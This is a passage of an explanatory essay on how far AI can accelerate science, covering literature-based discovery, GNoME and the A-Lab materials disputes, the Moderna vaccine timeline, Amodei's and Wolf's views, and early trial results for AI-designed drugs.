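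Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and said Claude's contribution was to notice what lay beside it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

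If his drafts reached the model, the discovery would resemble GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions, which turned out to be in existing papers. If they didn't, Claude found in less than a day a pattern that very few people had noticed in data scientists had already collected, which would support the existing-data claim. Mestre's account also helps support that claim, because it shows that people could find the pattern. His four years can't be compared directly with Claude's 21 hours, since his group did more in that time than spot the pattern.

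Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic has not published the exact prompts and only the company can examine its training data. A cleaner test would use a model whose training ended before anyone had studied the system. Whoever deserves the credit, people still have to learn by experiment what ART does, as they did with CRISPR.

### Why so few discoveries from so much knowledge?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why language models, which have memorised a large part of what humans have written, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. His question has troubled people who believe the recombination claim.

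The economist Alex Tabarrok joked that they had, and that "we just haven't asked them". In *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he wrote that this had become less clear and that Patel said nobody had given him a good answer.

One possible answer is that a model can know two facts without ever comparing them. Thirty million papers make about 450 trillion pairs. A model that spent one second on each pair would need 14 million years, and a million copies would need 14 years. Most of the pairs would be useless, so the model would also need to be good at choosing which ones to compare. Gwern Branwen has suggested that models make few unexpected connections because they think only when someone gives them a task, whereas people's minds wander while they wash the dishes. He proposed letting models use spare computing time to combine ideas at random and keep the interesting results.

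Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way companies train their models. According to a report on Slashdot, he thinks this produces "overly compliant helpers" that fill gaps between known facts instead of questioning what they have learned. His criticism applies more to inventing a new theory than to recombination, since filling gaps between known facts is what Swanson did.

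Patel himself later argued that models lack some basic human abilities, chiefly the ability to learn on the job. New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes his essay, which is about ordinary office work, but the point could matter for discovery too. A scientist can think about a problem for years, build up a feel for it and recognise the missing piece when it appears. A model that starts afresh with each conversation lacks that background when it comes across the same piece.

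People are not very good at finding such links either. Millions of them looked at maps on which South America would fit against Africa before anyone proposed that continents move. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace realised that nature could do something similar. So Patel's imaginary person with a perfect memory might make fewer discoveries than Patel expects.

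By late 2026, models had made new connections, so his question needs rewording. Examples include GPT-6 Astra's proof, which recombined papers from 2016 and 2019, and Robin's much less certain suggestion of ripasudil. Tabarrok's joke looks better than it did in 2025, since many of these results came after people built systems that repeatedly ask models for hypotheses and sort the answers. The part about cures remains open. None of the systems described here has found a treatment that a trial has shown to help patients, though that may be partly because trials take a long time.

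### When the published findings are wrong

Every link in a chain of published findings has to be true, and many findings in biology don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six, or 11 per cent. A year earlier, scientists at Bayer had reported that their own results fully matched the published findings in only about a quarter of 67 projects.

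Neither company published enough detail for others to check these figures. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its final results in 2021, was much more open. Its scientists planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers. They couldn't write a full plan for any of the 193 without asking the original authors for more information, and some authors didn't help. An AI that had only the papers would face the same gaps.

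The project judged each result by several standards. Of the 97 positive findings it could assess this way, 40 per cent met most of the standards. Positive effects were typically 85 per cent smaller in the repeat experiments. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original was wrong, because the cells or the technique might have differed. But someone who wants to build on the finding needs an effect that survives such differences.

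Suppose each published finding has a 40 per cent chance of holding up, independently of the others. Swanson's pattern needs two links, from A to B and from B to C, so the chance that both hold is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The chance falls to 6.4 per cent for a hypothesis with three links and about 1 per cent for one with five. If every finding were 90 per cent reliable, the five-link hypothesis would have a 59 per cent chance. Unreliable findings therefore weaken long chains of reasoning the most, and those are where a superintelligence should have the greatest advantage over people.

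A conclusion is much more likely to be right if several separate routes lead to it. If three independent two-link routes suggest that a drug works, and each has a 16 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.84³, or 41 per cent. With eleven routes, the number Swanson gave for magnesium, it rises to 85 per cent. Real routes are less independent than this, because the same laboratory or mistaken assumption may lie behind several of them. Even a sound route shows only that the drug should have some effect, which may be too small to help a patient.

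A superintelligence could give more weight to large studies and to results that several laboratories had found, and look for signs of error or fraud. People can already do some of this. When researchers let groups of scientists bet on which of 103 findings, mostly from psychology, would survive a repeat, the bets correctly predicted the outcome 73 per cent of the time. If an AI could pick out findings with an 80 per cent chance of being right, a three-link hypothesis would have a 51 per cent chance of being right instead of 6.4 per cent.

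Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished. If nobody has written about a promising link, a reader can't tell from the papers alone whether it is a missed opportunity or whether several laboratories have tried it and given up.

AI systems can also add their own mistakes. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a model that predicted what hundreds of poorly understood enzymes do. It did well on the standard test, but hundreds of its new predictions were almost certainly wrong. It predicted that one enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* makes a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It gave another enzyme a function that an experiment had ruled out a decade earlier. A more careful reader could have caught both errors from existing knowledge. If nobody catches such errors, they become part of the literature that the next AI reads.

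Testing the final conclusion is often easier than checking every link behind it. If each three-link hypothesis has a 6.4 per cent chance of being sound, an AI would have to try about sixteen to expect one to be sound. That number is manageable in a laboratory, since the researchers working with Robin tested fifteen drugs or combinations on cells in two rounds. But sixteen trials the size of the fish-oil study would need about 500 patients.

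## New materials: many predictions and few laboratories to test them

Robin proposed only a few dozen drugs, so scientists could test the best ones. Since 2023, software has given materials scientists hundreds of thousands of possible new crystals, far more than they can test, and they have made only a tiny fraction of them. Their field therefore gives some idea of how much having many candidates speeds up invention when testing stays slow.

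### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Metals, salts, most ceramics and the silicon in computer chips are crystals. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had predicted a vast number of new ones.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME predicts new crystals. It starts from known crystals and swaps some of their elements for others, which produced more than a billion candidates. A neural network estimates the energy of each one. A slower program then checks the best candidates using an approximate form of quantum physics, and the developers retrain the network on the results. The share of the network's choices that passed this check rose from less than 6 per cent at the start to more than 80 per cent after six rounds. That figure measures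 how well one calculation predicts another, not how often a chemist could make the crystal.

To pass, a crystal has to be stable, meaning its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in existing databases. When the developers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained. The databases previously contained about 48,000 stable crystals.

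Google DeepMind (2023) reported that outside laboratories had already made 736 of the new crystals independently. That is about one in 500, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so it isn't a success rate. The 736 matches show that GNoME can correctly predict crystals that weren't in its training data, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so, especially since chemists tend to make compounds similar to ones they already know.

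### Were the crystals new or useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of predicted compounds that were new, useful and possible to make. They picked ten entries at random from the full list and found a known crystal with a matching structure for each.

Many of the predictions go wrong by giving each element its own fixed places in the crystal when the elements would really mix at random. Terbium and samarium atoms, for example, are nearly the same size and have the same charge in many compounds, so they mix in a hot furnace. GNoME's calculations miss this because they assume a temperature of absolute zero. It is like listing every regular arrangement of brown and white eggs in a box as a separate product, when the packer fills the box at random. A crystal listed as new is therefore often a slight variation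 on a known one.

Cheetham and Seshadri also counted nearly 42,000 entries, about 11 per cent of the list, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so nobody is likely to build anything from those compounds.

Ten entries are a small sample, however. If 5 per cent of the 381,000 crystals on the list, or about 19,000, had completely new structures, ten random picks would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). Cheetham and Seshadri welcomed the idea of a longer list because they had found that most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring compounds that chemists already know.

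One such compound is magnesium diboride. Chemists knew its structure by the 1950s, and laboratories could buy it from a catalogue. In 2001 Japanese physicists discovered that it conducts electricity without resistance at up to 39 degrees above absolute zero, much warmer than any similar compound. For almost half a century, nobody had cooled it and checked. The theory of ordinary superconductors dates from 1957, and physicists have since used it to calculate roughly the right temperature from the crystal's structure. A superintelligence could perhaps have picked magnesium diboride out of the compounds already known decades earlier, without needing a longer list. Someone could then have confirmed the prediction in an afternoon with a sample and some liquid helium.

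### The A-Lab's seventeen days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an attempt to close the gap between predicting crystals and making them. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the results with X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

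The software based its first recipes on a collection of about 33,000 published ones. For each target, it looked for the most similar known material and borrowed the ingredients from that material's recipe. When those recipes failed, another program used the results to choose different ones. Most of the successes came from the first recipes, which is good evidence that published knowledge can guide a machine to make something it has not made before.

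But the A-Lab's products are hard to identify. X-rays scatter from a powder at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, and software looks for the mixture of compounds that best reproduces the pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the results one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which the elements mix at random, a problem that also affects GNoME's list. In other cases, known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

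Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of this in *Author Correction* (*Nature*, 2026). They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. The count is now 36 successes out of 57 targets. Four earlier successes are now considered inconclusive, and one target has been removed because it was in the software's training data by mistake. They say that by "new" they meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science.

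The two sides still count successes differently. The A-Lab's researchers accept a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues often regard the same powder as a known material. In many cases, the robots may therefore have made roughly what the researchers asked for without discovering anything.

Leeman and colleagues found the problems by examining data the A-Lab had already collected, so a smarter analyst could have caught them without new experiments. But for the four inconclusive compounds, the target and other known compounds would produce X-ray diffraction patterns too similar to tell apart. Even a superintelligence would need a different kind of measurement to determine which one the lab had made.

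### From a crystal to a battery

GNoME's list includes 528 promising lithium-ion conductors. Engineers would like to use solids like these in batteries in place of the flammable liquid. Even if one of them does conduct well, most of the work of developing a battery with it would remain.

Someone first has to find a recipe, because the formula gives only the proportions of the elements in the finished crystal. Those proportions may be wrong for the starting ingredients. In *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026), researchers making sodium conductors at the A-Lab added 10 per cent extra sodium carbonate to every sample, because some sodium escapes in the furnace. Of the 353 recipes in the A-Lab's first campaign, only 30 per cent produced their target. Eleven of the 17 compounds it failed to make involved reactions that were too slow. Two more compounds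 formed when the researchers reground some of the powders by hand and heated them further. Three other failures probably came from errors in the calculations that had predicted the compounds would be stable.

The sample then has to be pure enough to measure. The A-Lab stopped improving a recipe once the target made up more than half of the powder, which would be far too impure for a battery. Researchers must measure how well the pure material conducts, check that it survives contact with the electrodes and moist air, and press it into a thin sheet that doesn't crack. Then they have to build batteries and charge and discharge them until they wear out. If a battery must survive 1,000 cycles of four hours each, the test takes 167 days. A manufacturer also needs to find out whether it can make the material by the ton at a reasonable price.

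Few predictions lead even to a confirmed crystal. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a search in which scientists removed compounds with rare or toxic elements from an AI's predictions and chose six finalists. They reported making one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. They expect the next search to go faster now that they have done it once.

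### Faster robots and slow furnaces

A newer version of the A-Lab works inside a sealed box of nitrogen, so it can handle materials that air would ruin. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to look for lithium conductors, with AI agents running on GPT-5 proposing what to make next. Some agents looked for odd results and suggested explanations to test, while others looked for patterns across all the samples.

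The robots need about 76 minutes to weigh, mix and grind a sample and prepare it for the X-ray machine. Heating takes 21 hours. If the robots did all their work instantly, a sample would be ready only about 6 per cent sooner. The laboratory can heat twelve samples at a time, six in each of its two furnaces, and more furnaces would allow more. But an agent that uses the results of one batch to design the next would still have to wait for the heating to finish.

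The laboratory made and tested 352 samples during the campaign. The agents may have improved with experience. Of the first 75 samples they proposed, one was both reasonably pure and a good conductor, compared with four of the last 75. These numbers are so small that luck could explain the difference.

Other materials form much faster. A system called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make tiny lead-free crystals glow more brightly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. It worked this quickly by using small droplets as separate reaction vessels. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes another system, Rainbow, whose four robotic modules made 3,648 batches of light-emitting crystals and then increased production 30-fold. The start-up Radical AI says it can make and measure more than 25 alloys in a day,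 according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

Some of these laboratories have found materials that may be useful. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D. Wymyślił im je komputer* (2026) reports that a team led by Yu Zou found six promising alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium in a few weeks. One of them, intended for the cooler front part of jet engines, kept its hardness when hot about 4.5 per cent better than a widely used alloy. This is a solid improvement, but researchers would not have needed decades to find it.

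Robots can also take over work that depends on skilled hands. Physicists study graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by stacking sheets at precise angles under a microscope, and a small slip ruins the sample. A Chinese robot built about 100 such stacks in roughly 200 hours, according to Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures*. In a separate series, it made 44 attempts at the angle where graphene can become a superconductor. The team measured 16 finished devices, and nine superconducted. So a lack of tacit knowledge need not be a permanent barrier for an AI, although this team needed data from many stacking runs to refine the robot's movements. Laboratories in this field still depend on very pure crystals of another material from a single Japanese institute.

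People still work in these laboratories, though they do less of the routine work than before. At the nitrogen-filled laboratory, someone seals each X-ray sample by hand. For *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), another A-Lab project, human experts checked all 1,950 of the software's X-ray analyses. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, published in November 2026, describes the same arrangement. When the experts disagree with the software, they redo the analysis themselves. These checks are partly a sign that the laboratory learned from the earlier dispute.

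At the speed of its first campaign, the A-Lab would need about 310 years to attempt every crystal on GNoME's list, and a thousand A-Labs would need less than four months. These estimates are too optimistic, because the researchers had chosen targets that were stable in air and had easily available ingredients. Still, testing is slow partly because there are too few laboratories, and money could relieve that shortage.

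### Six ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the fullest answer to this. It lists six ways thinking can shorten the wait for results but gives few details, so most of the materials examples here are not theirs.

An AI can look for the answer in old observations. The A-Lab already does a little of this. Its software records what each pair of powders forms when they react, and skips a recipe that would only lead to a mixture it has already recorded. This can cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80 per cent. Published papers are much less helpful because, as Walters and colleagues point out, chemists rarely report the recipes that failed. To fill that gap, they had to run new experiments, using the A-Lab to react 46 common ingredients in all 1,035 possible pairs. Smit and Garcia (2026), in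 *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, likewise argue that materials science has too little data for the approach that worked well with language and images.

Another method is to find a quicker test that is just as reliable. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so a battery kept 30 °C hotter than usual may age about eight times as fast, which would shorten the 167-day test to three weeks. But heat can also start reactions that never happen in normal use, and engineers often discover this only by comparing the hot batteries with others that have aged slowly.

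If no quick test is reliable enough, an AI could run many rough ones at once, which helps most when their errors are independent. If a rapid scan identifies a compound correctly 70 per cent of the time, the majority of fifteen independent scans would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The A-Lab's errors weren't independent, because the predicted crystals all had neatly ordered atoms. Scanning the powders fifteen times would mostly have repeated the mistake.

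Researchers can also combine tests, which gives messier data but saves time if the analysis is quick. A chemist who wants to know which of seven changes improve a ceramic would need 128 samples (2⁷) to try every combination. With a standard statistical design, the chemist can change several things at once and estimate all seven effects from eight samples. This works if each change has about the same effect whatever the others are. If one additive helps only at high temperatures, the eight results may fit several explanations equally well, and the chemist has to make more samples to choose between them.

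Building a better instrument can save more time than any of these. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering one bacterium that produces every drug an AI wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs separately. PoLARIS's droplets are a real example on a smaller scale, but they suit crystals that form quickly in a liquid. Many ceramics need hours in a furnace because atoms move slowly through solid grains. Someone also has to build the new instrument and check its readings against known samples.

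Finally, an AI can skip the test and prepare for all its best guesses, as the builders of the first GPS satellites did. An engineer who doesn't know which of two coatings will protect a turbine blade might use both, if the layers stick to each other and the extra weight is acceptable. This only works if at least one guess is right. A power line designed to work with any of ten possible superconductors is useless if none of them superconducts.

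Together, these methods could greatly shorten some projects. A thousand 21-hour heating cycles, run one after another, take about two years and five months. An AI that learned enough from each cycle to need only 50 would finish in 44 days. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how large the saving would be, and nobody has measured one that big in a laboratory like the A-Lab. But their list weakens the common assumption that an AI would have to do the same experiments as a human team, in the same order.

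### What made the Human Genome Project faster?

Their main historical example, the Human Genome Project, did finish early and under budget, in 2003, but the work sped up sooner than they suggest. Laboratories produced most of the draft sequence in about fifteen months, between March 1999 and June 2000, then spent much of the remaining time closing gaps and correcting errors. About 8 per cent of the genome was still missing in 2003. Another group of scientists completed the sequence in 2022 with machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA.

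Some of the speed came from thought, in the form of new software. In 2000 Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took about a month to write the program that put the public project's fragments of DNA in order. Other researchers had written software that estimated how reliable each letter of the sequence was, so people no longer had to inspect every reading.

Money and machines mattered at least as much. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years, using about 300 new automatic machines that cost roughly $300,000 each. The public project responded by moving up its deadline and buying many similar machines, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because designing those machines also took hard thought. But the project went faster largely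 because a competitor appeared and laboratories could buy more equipment.

Later progress in sequencing is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. Sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and little more than $1,000 by 2017, mainly because engineers invented machines that read millions of fragments at the same time. This nearly 100,000-fold improvement is the kind their list describes. It also took sixteen years of designing, building and testing machines, though an AI could presumably have shortened some of that work.

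DNA sequencing was an unusually good candidate for this treatment because scientists already had a working method when the project began, and a genome splits easily into pieces that separate machines can read. By contrast, engineers could test a thousand new jet engine alloys at once in a thousand furnaces, but they couldn't confirm in a week that one of them will last ten years unless they already had a quicker test they trusted.

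## A vaccine designed in two days and authorised in eleven months

Moderna, an American company, designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020. Making and testing it took the next eleven months. Even when a design looks right on a screen, vaccine developers have to wait to learn what it does in people, just as the engineers had to wait with the new jet engine alloy.

The vaccine is made of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike that the coronavirus uses to get into cells. A vaccinated person's cells make copies of the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To design such a vaccine, scientists need the virus's genetic sequence but not a sample of the virus.

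Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on the vaccine's sequence on 13 January, according to the company's announcement in Pharma's Almanac (2020). The first batch was finished on 7 February and shipped on 24 February, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The first volunteer was injected on 16 March, 63 days after the vaccine's sequence was final (Moderna, 2020). The trial testing whether the vaccine prevents illness began on 27 July, according to NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

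| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the sequence | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 | 12% |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 | 6% |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial and FDA review | 27 July–18 December | 144 | 42% |

In the speed-up formula, p is 2/342. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made the whole project 1.006 times faster, and the FDA could have authorised it two days earlier, on 16 December.

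Before Moderna could start its large trial, it needed safety results and antibody measurements from the first volunteers, according to a development plan it presented to US vaccine advisers (Moderna, 2020). It also needed evidence from animals that the vaccine protected them and didn't make the disease worse. An experimental vaccine against another respiratory virus had made disease worse in the 1960s. Some vaccinated children became much sicker than unvaccinated children when they caught the virus, and two died.

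In the large trial, about 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers waited for some of them to catch Covid-19 in ordinary life. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, which makes the vaccine about 94 per cent effective (1 − 11/185 ≈ 0.94). How long they waited depended on how fast the virus was spreading. A clever planner could have shortened the wait by picking towns where an outbreak was about to start, but the trial would still have needed some participants to fall ill.

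The German company CureVac also put mRNA for a stabilised spike into tiny fat droplets, but its vaccine was only 48 per cent effective. CureVac used unmodified mRNA and a lower dose, and ran its trial when newer variants of the virus were circulating. Some scientists had suspected that the unmodified mRNA would be a problem. So a superintelligence might have ranked the two vaccines correctly from their designs, but predicting that they would be 94 and 48 per cent effective would have been much harder.

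### What the two days relied on

The same dates can also be used to argue for the power of thought. The design took two days because most of the vaccine had already been developed before the virus appeared.

The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies against the later shape protect less well. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, which is unusually stiff, held it in its first shape. The review *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* describes how Moderna and its rivals Pfizer and BioNTech used this change for the new virus. They also had a delivery method. Bare mRNA breaks down quickly and rarely gets into cells, so they packed it in fat droplets called lipid nanoparticles.

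Moderna had also practised. Its COVID-19 vaccine was the company's tenth vaccine against an infectious disease to enter human trials, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020). Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that an earlier vaccine, against Zika, had taken ten months, which was a company record at the time. When the coronavirus appeared, Moderna and the NIH were already planning to time how quickly they could make a vaccine against a new virus.

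The share of time spent on thinking therefore depends on when we say the project began. In 1990 researchers reported that mice injected with mRNA made the protein it encoded. If the project began then, it lasted thirty years, and the question is what took so long.

Injected mRNA caused inflammation, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that they could largely prevent this by swapping one of its building blocks for a slightly altered version that cells make naturally. They found this by exposing immune cells to different kinds of RNA and seeing which ones caused a reaction. Chemists had known about such altered building blocks since the 1950s, but biologists had only just identified the sensors that set off the reaction. An AI reading the journals of 1990 might have put altered RNA on a list of things to try, without knowing that it would work.

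Persuading people also took years. Karikó struggled to get grants throughout the 1990s, and her university demoted her. Amodei links to a profile of her as an example of how discoveries are delayed when other scientists don't support them. Even in March 2020, the review *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2* noted that no mRNA vaccine had reached the market, and warned that setting quality standards and checking safety might take longer as a result.

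Researchers couldn't design the stabilised spike until electron microscopes improved in the 2010s and they could see a coronavirus spike in enough detail. The MERS work appeared in 2017. Chemists developed the fat droplets by trial and error, testing hundreds of ingredients in animals. Regulators approved the first drug that used the droplets to carry RNA in 2018.

Moderna also had funding. *Timeline of Moderna* records that it raised $110 million from investors in November 2013, around the time DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding the company's work on pandemics. In April 2020 another US agency promised up to $483 million for the Covid-19 vaccine alone.

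Nobody knows exactly how much of the thirty years was lost to missing ideas and disbelief. If it was ten years, an AI that removed both would have made the project 1.5 times as fast, and if it was twenty, three times as fast. Either gain is far larger than the 0.6 per cent we get by counting from January 2020, but the AI would still have needed at least a decade of laboratory work.

### Why drugs take ten years

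Most medicines take much longer than Moderna's vaccine did. The median time in clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the median has not fallen steadily.

A drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests its safety, usually in a few dozen healthy people, phase 2 looks for signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in a much larger group. Only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter trials win approval, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report, adds that this has changed little in decades. A little over half of the failures in phases 2 and 3 happen because the drug doesn't work well enough, and more than a quarter because it isn't safe. A drug that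 reaches these phases has usually already worked in cells and in animals, as Robin's eye drug has worked in cells. Chemists can make a molecule that blocks exactly the enzyme they targeted and then find that blocking it doesn't help patients.

An AI that chose better drug candidates would raise the success rate without making any trial shorter, so patients would still wait ten years. Suppose it triples the rate from 12 to 36 per cent. A company that tests 100 drugs then gets 36 approved instead of 12. If it tests ten drugs for one disease at the same time, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises from 72 per cent (1 − 0.88¹⁰) to 99 per cent (1 − 0.64¹⁰).

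Patients gain much more if the company can afford only one drug at a time. If each failure takes four years to detect, the company should expect about seven failures before its first success at the old rate, and patients would wait 39 years. The new rate cuts that to fewer than two expected failures and a wait of 17 years.

A very effective drug can also be tested in a smaller trial. In a standard design, each group needs roughly 16 × (s/d)² patients, where d is the average benefit and s is how much results vary from patient to patient. If s is 10 points of blood pressure, a drug that lowers blood pressure by 2 points needs 400 patients in each group, and one that lowers it by 10 points needs only 16. Recruiting 32 patients is much quicker than recruiting 800, but a trial that follows each patient for a year still takes at least a year.

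Safety testing can't be shortened in the same way. If 15,000 people take a medicine and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000. Doctors recognised that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received them.

### A century of biology in ten years?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI, which he imagines as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

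Amodei expects these AIs to work as a senior biologist does, inventing methods and designing experiments. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that they would only analyse old data. He bases his estimate on the view that the marginal returns to intelligence are high in biology. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds, because people learn things from them that nobody can deduce. On this point he agrees with critics of the pure "just ask" argument.

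Amodei's forecast depends heavily on trials getting shorter. If they still took ten years, a drug the AI designed on its first day would reach patients just as the decade his forecast covers ended. He thinks they could take about a year. In his view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The average cancer drug, for example, adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Better biology should produce drugs with larger effects, and regulators already move faster for those.

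The Covid-19 vaccines are his main evidence, and he says regulators arguably should have approved them in about two months. Nobody had received a dose of Moderna's vaccine two months after China shared the genome, and two months after the first dose, the company had encouraging antibody results from eight volunteers. Approving the vaccine then would have meant trusting that the antibodies would prevent disease. They did, but a regulator who relied on antibody results in every case could also have approved CureVac's vaccine, which turned out to be less effective.

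Covid-19 was also an unusually easy disease to run a trial on. Millions of people were catching it, and the vaccine protected people within weeks. Many cancers return only after years, and Amodei himself says that drugs against ageing will need some faster way of testing. Governments also can't run thirty emergency programmes on the scale of 2020 at once, although a much richer world could run more.

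Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face doubts the earlier step, in which AI makes the discoveries. In *The Einstein AI model*, he writes that the essay amazed him on first reading but seemed like wishful thinking on the second. He expects present methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers", partly because of his own experience. He had always been a top student but became what he calls a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to invent anything that wasn't in a book or to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same kind of student, since they measure progress with very hard exams that have known answers. He says the models fill gaps between known facts, which he calls "manifold filling". He told Fortune (2025) that mastering Go is impressive but inventing it was harder.

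Wolf and Amodei both think that one or two big discoveries a year account for most of the progress, and both use the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. Amodei thinks the long delay in developing it shows that people miss connections. Wolf thinks someone had to ask whether a bacterial defence could be used for something completely different, and he doubts that a model trained to agree with its textbooks would generate that question.

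The history of mRNA partly supports each of them. In the 1990s most experts thought mRNA too fragile and too inflammatory to be a medicine, and a model trained on their papers might well have reproduced that judgement. But in January 2020 scientists were clearly filling a gap when they applied a known delivery method and a known way of stabilising the spike to a new virus. The resulting vaccine saved a great many lives, so Wolf is too dismissive when he calls everything outside the big discoveries "mostly noise".

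He wrote in his post that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and they have since done so in mathematics. But he also predicted that a model would soon find an unusually elegant proof, and said this wouldn't count as the kind of breakthrough he meant. He limited his argument to current trends, so it doesn't apply to a superintelligence built in some other way.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

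Early trial results are now available for drugs designed with AI. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of AI-assisted drugs from small companies succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for comparable drugs developed without AI. They did about as well as the others in phase 2, and too few have finished phase 3 to compare. If the usual phase 1 success rate is 50 per cent and nothing else changes, a rise to 75 per cent would lift the overall success rate from 12 to 18 per cent.

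This pattern makes sense. Software is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and that don't stick to the wrong proteins, which helps in phase 1. Phase 2 tests whether the theory of the disease is right, and most of the AI-assisted drugs in Roland's comparison aim at targets biologists already knew.

Others have found a better result in phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites the research firm PitchBook, which put the success rate at 40 per cent, against an industry average of 29. But AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Even if all ten were in phase 2, ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* put the rate at 45 per cent, again from limited data.

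The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In a trial of 606 patients, more than 35 per cent of those who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Takeda Canada's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Achieved Significantly Greater Complete Skin Clearance Than Deucravacitinib* (2026). That was over 2.5 times the rate for deucravacitinib, an approved drug. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

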